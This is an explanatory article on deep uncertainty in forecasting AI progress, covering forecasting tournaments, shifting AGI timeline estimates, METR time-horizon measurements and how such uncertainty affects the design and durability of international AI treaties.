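# Deep uncertainty in AI forecasting and the durability of international agreements

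## What is deep uncertainty, and why does a treaty need forecasts?

Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Policy analysts use the term for long-range problems such as sustainable development and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Experts disagree by decades about when machines will match people at most cognitive work, and they also disagree about how dangerous such machines would be. Governments that want to limit AI by international agreement may have to negotiate before experts settle either question. Treaty drafters rely on some forecast of the coming years when they write definitions, limits and dates.

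### From risk to deep uncertainty

The idea goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) limited "risk", which ordinarily covers almost any chance of loss, to cases where people know the odds, and used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not.

People can know the odds in two ways. Sometimes they can calculate them. A perfect die has six faces and nothing favours any one of them, so the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to check by throwing the die a few hundred thousand times. Otherwise they have to count past cases. Nobody can work out from first principles how likely a building is to burn, but an insurer with records of thousands of buildings can see what share burn each year. Once a business knows the share, it can treat the loss as an ordinary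 cost. Champagne makers, for example, lose a fairly constant proportion of their bottles to bursting and include that loss in the price.

Knight called a situation uncertain when its probabilities can be neither calculated nor found by counting past cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can add up costs and likely sales, arrive at a figure, and say how confident they are in it. But the situation is too unlike any other for past cases to test that confidence. Knight called such figures "estimates" and warned against mistaking them for measured probabilities.

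He did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, and with a loose enough definition of similarity, one could count how many factory extensions have succeeded. He also granted that a person facing a one-off choice has to act on some figure and will treat it much the same whether or not anyone has measured it. The insurer has an advantage only over many cases, because it can be wrong about one house and still be right about ten thousand as a group.

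At RAND, a US policy research organisation, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the idea further for decisions whose effects run over decades. On their definition, deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the conceptual model, meaning how the main forces that shape the future act on one another;
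2. the probabilities to put on the key variables in that model;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight was writing mostly about one person who doesn't know the odds. The RAND definition also covers a group whose members are each confident but disagree with one another, which is closer to the situation of governments negotiating a treaty. It includes disagreement about values too, so two governments with identical forecasts can still be in deep uncertainty if one fears an accident and the other fears falling behind.

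Lempert and colleagues therefore warned that a policy tuned to a single best guess may fail when the guess turns out wrong, and that over long periods some surprise is inevitable, partly because people who are not yet in charge will make their own decisions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a shorter and more recent guide, contrasts this "predict-then-act" planning with the search for policies that hold up across many futures.

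### A die, a flood and AGI

A throw of a die raises none of the three problems, and a flood estimate raises a little of the second. In the 1960s the US government based its flood insurance programme on the flood that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any year, commonly called the "100-year flood". As the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, hydrologists fit a probability distribution to the highest flow a gauge recorded in each year and read the 1% level off it. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

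Hydrologists can calculate the estimate's margin of error. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, they are 90% sure that the 1% flood would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. They can also be wrong in ways that are harder to measure, because new paving, new dams and a changing climate alter the river, and the old records then no longer describe it accurately. Even so, they have records to work from, and everyone agrees on what a flood is.

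Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have neither of these advantages. AGI roughly means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists about eight. Some require AI to do most economically valuable work, while others require it to pursue goals independently, automate AI research, or change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the paper, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

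All three parts of the RAND definition apply to AGI. It has never arrived, so forecasters have no past arrivals to fit a curve to, and no expert has a track record of predicting it. Forecasters do publish probabilities, and these may be the best figures available, but in Knight's terms they are estimates. Researchers also dispute the underlying model, including whether today's methods can lead to AGI at all. And Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

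The same report does find that some inputs are useful for prediction, such as trends in computing hardware and the regular improvement in models as developers trained them with more computing power. But it is difficult to predict from those inputs what a future system will do and what will happen as a result.

### What people forecast about AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes quickly. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies released new models, and each led the rankings until the next overtook it.

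Developers make a model by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers train a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. In December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for the frontier model Claude Opus 4.5. Sarma and colleagues note that this was above the exponential trend of earlier models. The model still fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly software work, so the figure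 cannot be assumed to hold for nursing or diplomacy.

Forecasts about AI concern three things, and arguments often go wrong because people mix them up. A forecast of *capability* is about what a system will be able to do. A forecast of *pace* is about when it will be able to do it, and how quickly one advance will follow another. A forecast of *harm* is about the resulting damage, which depends on who uses the system, for what, and how well others can defend themselves.

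A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A system well short of AGI might still help an attacker break into computer networks or design a pathogen, so expecting AGI to be far off is no reason to expect serious harm to be equally far off. A capability can also exist for years before it changes much. Electric power took two to four decades to show up in the overall productivity of American manufacturing, although software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be correct.

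### What a treaty fixes in advance

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The convention's preamble describes *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that parties must keep their agreements, as universally recognised. This rule makes a treaty worth having, but it also means that a party's obligations do not lapse merely because a forecast they were based on proves wrong.

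Take an invented clause:

> For ten years after this treaty enters into force, no party shall allow anyone in its territory to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

It is short and looks precise. Almost every phrase in it rests on a forecast that the drafters have not written down.

The *thing regulated* here is a training run, so the drafters are betting that training will remain the main source of a model's abilities. If developers come to get most of their gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, or by having thousands of copies work together, the clause will not cover those gains.

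*The numerical limit* is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Negotiators might choose compute because officials can observe and administer it more easily than capability. But Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude because the same amount of compute can yield different capabilities, developers can stay just under the threshold, and companies often keep the relevant figures secret. In picking 10²⁶, the drafters also forecast harm. They assume that models below the threshold are tolerable and that models above it are dangerous enough to justify giving up any benefits they would have brought.

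Algorithmic progress also matters, though the clause does not mention it. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every *T* years. After *t* years, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP at signature takes only 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/T). If *T* is three years, a developer needs about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the treaty, a tenth of the limit. If *T* is one year, about 10²³ is enough, and a lawful run at the limit would be worth what 10²⁹ FLOP was worth at signature. Both rates are hypothetical, but the drafters of a real clause would need some estimate of the true rate, since the strictness of their cap in its final year depends on it. In this example, that strictness differs by a factor of a hundred between the two rates.

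*Verification*, or checking that other parties are complying, depends on a forecast about hardware. Inspectors can hope to find a very large training run if it needs a very large building full of specialised chips. A ten-year cap relies on that staying true for ten years. If chips became much cheaper, or developers learned to spread one run across many ordinary sites, the parties could no longer check compliance. Cheaper chips could also bring such runs within reach of states that never signed.

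The ten-year *duration* is a judgment about the pace of AI progress. If the time horizon doubled every year (again, a rate made up for illustration), it would grow about a thousandfold before the treaty expired. Nobody knows whether any such trend will last the decade, yet the drafters have fixed one number for a period in which the technology might stall or become unrecognisable.

The clause provides for neither *amendment* nor *withdrawal*, and omitting them also involves a forecast that the parties will either not need to change the text or manage to agree on changes when they do. The United Nations convention has general rules for both, including one for withdrawal from treaties that have no provision on it, and a separate article on a fundamental change of circumstances. Most drafters would rather write their own rules. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave, usually after a notice period.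 Six months' notice protects the other parties only if the departing state cannot gain a decisive lead in that time, or if they can respond before it does.

Uncertainty can therefore prevent governments from reaching an agreement. A government that expects dangerous systems within three years will value a compute cap very differently from one that expects none for thirty, and if neither can show that the other is wrong, they may never agree on a limit. If they do sign, the treaty depends on the forecasts they settled on, and an unexpected development can make it ineffective. Every party could stay under 10²⁶ FLOP and pass every inspection while developers lawfully built the systems that the cap was meant to prevent. Treaty obsolescence here means that a treaty is still in force but no longer serves its purpose. Governments that foresee this risk have another reason to hesitate before signing.

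## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Governments drafting an AI treaty would have to rely on forecasts, so the accuracy of earlier ones matters. The record is short, because most of the questions forecasters have answered have not come due yet. So far, forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, though some well-known predictions overestimated the pace of progress. Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but some of those forecasts have moved by years within a few months.

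### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers wanted them to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others were about the year 2100.

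The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Several concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Participants had forecast scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). They had also forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the study, gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

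| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Four such results together are harder to explain by luck. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent. General improvement in language models probably raised all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four.

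The participants greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underrate technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were too high by factors of about 30 and 60. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. A government therefore can't correct for expert error with a simple rule such as "expect more than they say".

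The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them in about the bottom 3% of participants. Yet individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both methods do well on rare events that do not occur and on things that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat extending the trend.

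The 38 questions scored so far were enough to distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones, but too few to show whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate overall. All of them came due within about three years, and accuracy over that period may not carry over to the ten or twenty years that a treaty might last. The scores are also no guide to whose long-range warnings to believe, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The next set of questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

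### A panel that answers every month

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. They answer a new set of questions each month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions they give a range as well as a best guess, so the organisers can separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation.

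One question in the first three rounds was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. Murphy and colleagues released that figure on 10 November 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

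One event can't refute a 60% forecast, and the panel did think this outcome more likely than not. But the question allowed about fifteen years, and AI took one. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so a minister who consulted only one expert could have heard an estimate far from the median.

AI also progressed faster than some of the panel's other forecasts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In a later round, the panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test,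 was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test's makers keep changing the problems, so scores on later sets could be lower.

The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the best figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December. The Forecasting Research Institute's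 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that more than seven months of the year remained.

The panel learns from such results, but slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

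### One year ahead

Forecasters have done better over a single year. At about the start of 2025 the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for general readers, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
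|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
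| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's reference figures. They were also an unusual group. Most had come to the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as those who expected them later.

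The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this doesn't explain the gap. If respondents had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, the fastest growth that many of them had in mind, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated the growth in public concern, expecting it to increase about fivefold when it rose by roughly half.

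One survey question concerned a risk much like those a treaty would address. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had reasoned that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also be rated "high" for giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of threat, and these forecasters had not expected that so soon.

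### Predictions that ran ahead of events

The best-known errors in the other direction are older. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and, from when he expected computers to match it, predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000, and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that these early forecasts hold up surprisingly well compared with what most people probably expected at the time. That may be true of Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, but anyone who had relied on Moravec's first date when drafting an agreement would have been badly misled.

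The most discussed recent example is "AI 2027", a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its early predictions against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

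The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Results also varied widely between predictions. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one commenter pointed out that the project itself estimated AI's speed-up of research work at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The reply was that the leading companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction when the project graded it, had since exceeded the prediction. The research speed-up mattered most to the scenario's argument, and at the time of the project's estimate the prediction for it had been much too early.

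### Moving dates for AGI

Most forecasts of AGI cannot be checked yet. Their stability still matters, because negotiators have to base a treaty on a particular date and will want to know how long forecasts are likely to stay near that date.

In the 2023 edition of a survey by the research group AI Impacts, thousands of people who publish AI research gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Respondents estimated either the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which the probability would reach a given level. The 2022 medians were 2060 and 2164, so in one year the first date moved 13 years closer and the second 48.

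Sarma and colleagues note that differences in wording can shift an answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Wording therefore matters about as much as a year of news. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most respondents had not thought much about the subject, which seems fair. The survey was still the most recent large one of its kind when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so the most commonly quoted expert date describes opinion in 2023.

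The monthly panel's experts gave a later date for a seemingly easier target. In the eighth round, AGI meant a system that outperforms a very good professional in every desk job at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

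Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", have a longer record of forecasts. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which each thought AGI was 50% likely. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

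| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasters had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were already later, so several newspapers were unfair to treat the later dates given in 2025 as a retreat from a firm prediction of 2027. The medians did move later, partly because progress was slightly slower than Kokotajlo had expected. The group also rebuilt its forecasting model, which moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. AI Futures Project researchers attribute this shift more to changes in how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research than to new evidence. They also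 found a programming error in the earlier model, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) described in *Timelines Forecast*. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives as one reason that time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as it had previously estimated. Another reason was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasting company FutureSearch had supplied the most cautious dates for the original scenario. After the same events, it moved its date for AI that can outdo the best engineers only from 2032 to 2031, according to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

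The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself was causing most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" (the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI) will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will match top experts across the board before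 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

The 4% is less damning than it looks, because Lifland and colleagues were comparing their model with METR's estimate, not a measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made mistakes. But other forecasters reacted the same way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but adds that there are many sceptics.

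These forecasts included ranges as well as medians. In April 2025 Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI able to outdo the best programmers would arrive between 2026 and some time after 2050, and every later revision fits inside that range. Such a wide range is an honest way to express deep uncertainty, but it gives little help to someone who has to write a single expiry date into a treaty. On Lifland's median in January 2026, a ten-year agreement signed that month would have expired about a year after AGI arrived, but on the November figures there is a substantial chance that AGI would exist for eight of the agreement's ten years.

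## Why is the pace of AI progress hard to predict?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive shift by years within months, partly because small changes in an assumption about growth greatly change the result. This sensitivity would be a problem even with perfect data, and forecasters' data are poor. Researchers are running short of tests hard enough for the best models, companies keep much of the strongest evidence private, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. Forecasts also influence investment and policy, which then alter the pace of progress. The supply of computing power is easier to predict, but only for a year or two ahead.

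### Small errors compound

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that, at a 50% success rate, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3 times in one year and about 380 times in five. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 10 times in one year and about 104,000 times in five. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. Five years of growth at the slower rate would raise that to about 10,000 hours, roughly five years of one person's full-time work. The faster rate would raise it to 2.8 million hours, or 1,400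 years of work, though the measure would probably no longer be meaningful by then.

Newer data support the faster rate, but even a well-measured doubling time leaves a wide range of forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is a solid result for most purposes. But if a 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10% either way, the time horizon could grow by a factor of between about 36,000 and 376,000 in five years. Over a ten-year treaty, the top of the range would be about a hundred times the bottom.

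### AI that does AI research

Those calculations assume that the doubling time stays fixed, and it may not. AI companies now use AI to write code and run experiments, which helps them build better AI that can do more of the next round of research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and experiments need chips that take time to make. Each doubling will take less time than the last if the feedback is stronger than these obstacles, and more time if it is weaker.

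Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 12 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) months, or about 54. If each takes 1.1 times as long, ten doublings take about 191 months.

| Doublings | Months if each takes 0.8 times as long | Months if all take the same time | Months if each takes 1.1 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
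| 2 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 29 | 36 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| 10 | 54 | 120 | 191 |

Ten doublings multiply the starting level by about a thousand, which takes four and a half years in the accelerating case and almost sixteen in the slowing one. In the accelerating case, the total time stays below 60 months however many doublings are added, so the formula implies unlimited growth within five years. Something would have to slow the process before then, but the formula can't be used to predict what or when.

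After two doublings, the accelerating and slowing cases are less than four months apart. A researcher could distinguish them at that stage only by dating each doubling to within a few weeks, and real measurements are much rougher. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings.

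A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company did. Growth in the total may stop accelerating once Anthropic makes up most of it, or slow down if Anthropic cannot keep up its earlier rate.

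Knowing exactly how much research AI does would be of limited help in predicting the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more and more automation just to maintain the current pace, because improvements become harder to find. AI's share of the work could then rise steeply while progress continued at the same rate.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would bring forecasters closer together. They asked eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in training compute with algorithmic progress. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups imagined tests in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended,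 month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups were small, but their forecasts nearly matched under that assumption. Both groups thought better-than-human scores on day-long tasks would be weak evidence, which is a problem because month-long projects are among the hardest things to test.

### Tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum, because it can then no longer measure progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Developers may also train models on material that contains the test questions, or aim their training at the test, so scores rise faster than the underlying ability.

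A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only measure it with tasks long enough to challenge the models. By early 2026 it had few of these, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. In January Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after Opus 4.6's result, she wrote that the forecast already felt much too low. METR then added longer and harder tasks, and its November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate. The most likely explanation is that figures from the old and new sets of tasks are not comparable, which makes the trend hard to estimate even for people who follow the measure closely.

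Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks. For an AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler also found that every horizon could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

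The largest gap in the evidence concerns models' judgment. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can train models on millions of such problems and evaluators can score the answers easily. Nobody can automatically check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score, but it is difficult to say by how much, so a forecaster who extends the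 trend from coding has to assume that judgment will follow the same trend.

Records of everyday work suggest a large gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections from critics, including that the benchmark index behind the projections may be unsuitable and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. These problems could shrink the gap considerably, but their effects would have to be very large to close it.

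### Companies hold the best evidence

The companies that do AI research hold the most useful data on whether AI is speeding it up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate led forecasters to move their dates in November.

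Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore check the conclusion only against weaker evidence, and that evidence supports a wide range of answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the published numbers. They come mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

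| Calculation | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

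The shape of the curve is also disputed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, replots the published scores and finds that they also fit a single large jump, when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see the jump and no change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A government that relied on public releases might therefore conclude that progress was on trend while Anthropic's own data showed it speeding up.

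Even full access to the evidence would leave some questions open. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Causes are harder to establish than rates. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but only tentatively credited about 80% of it to AI. Interviews may also mislead. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but that is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

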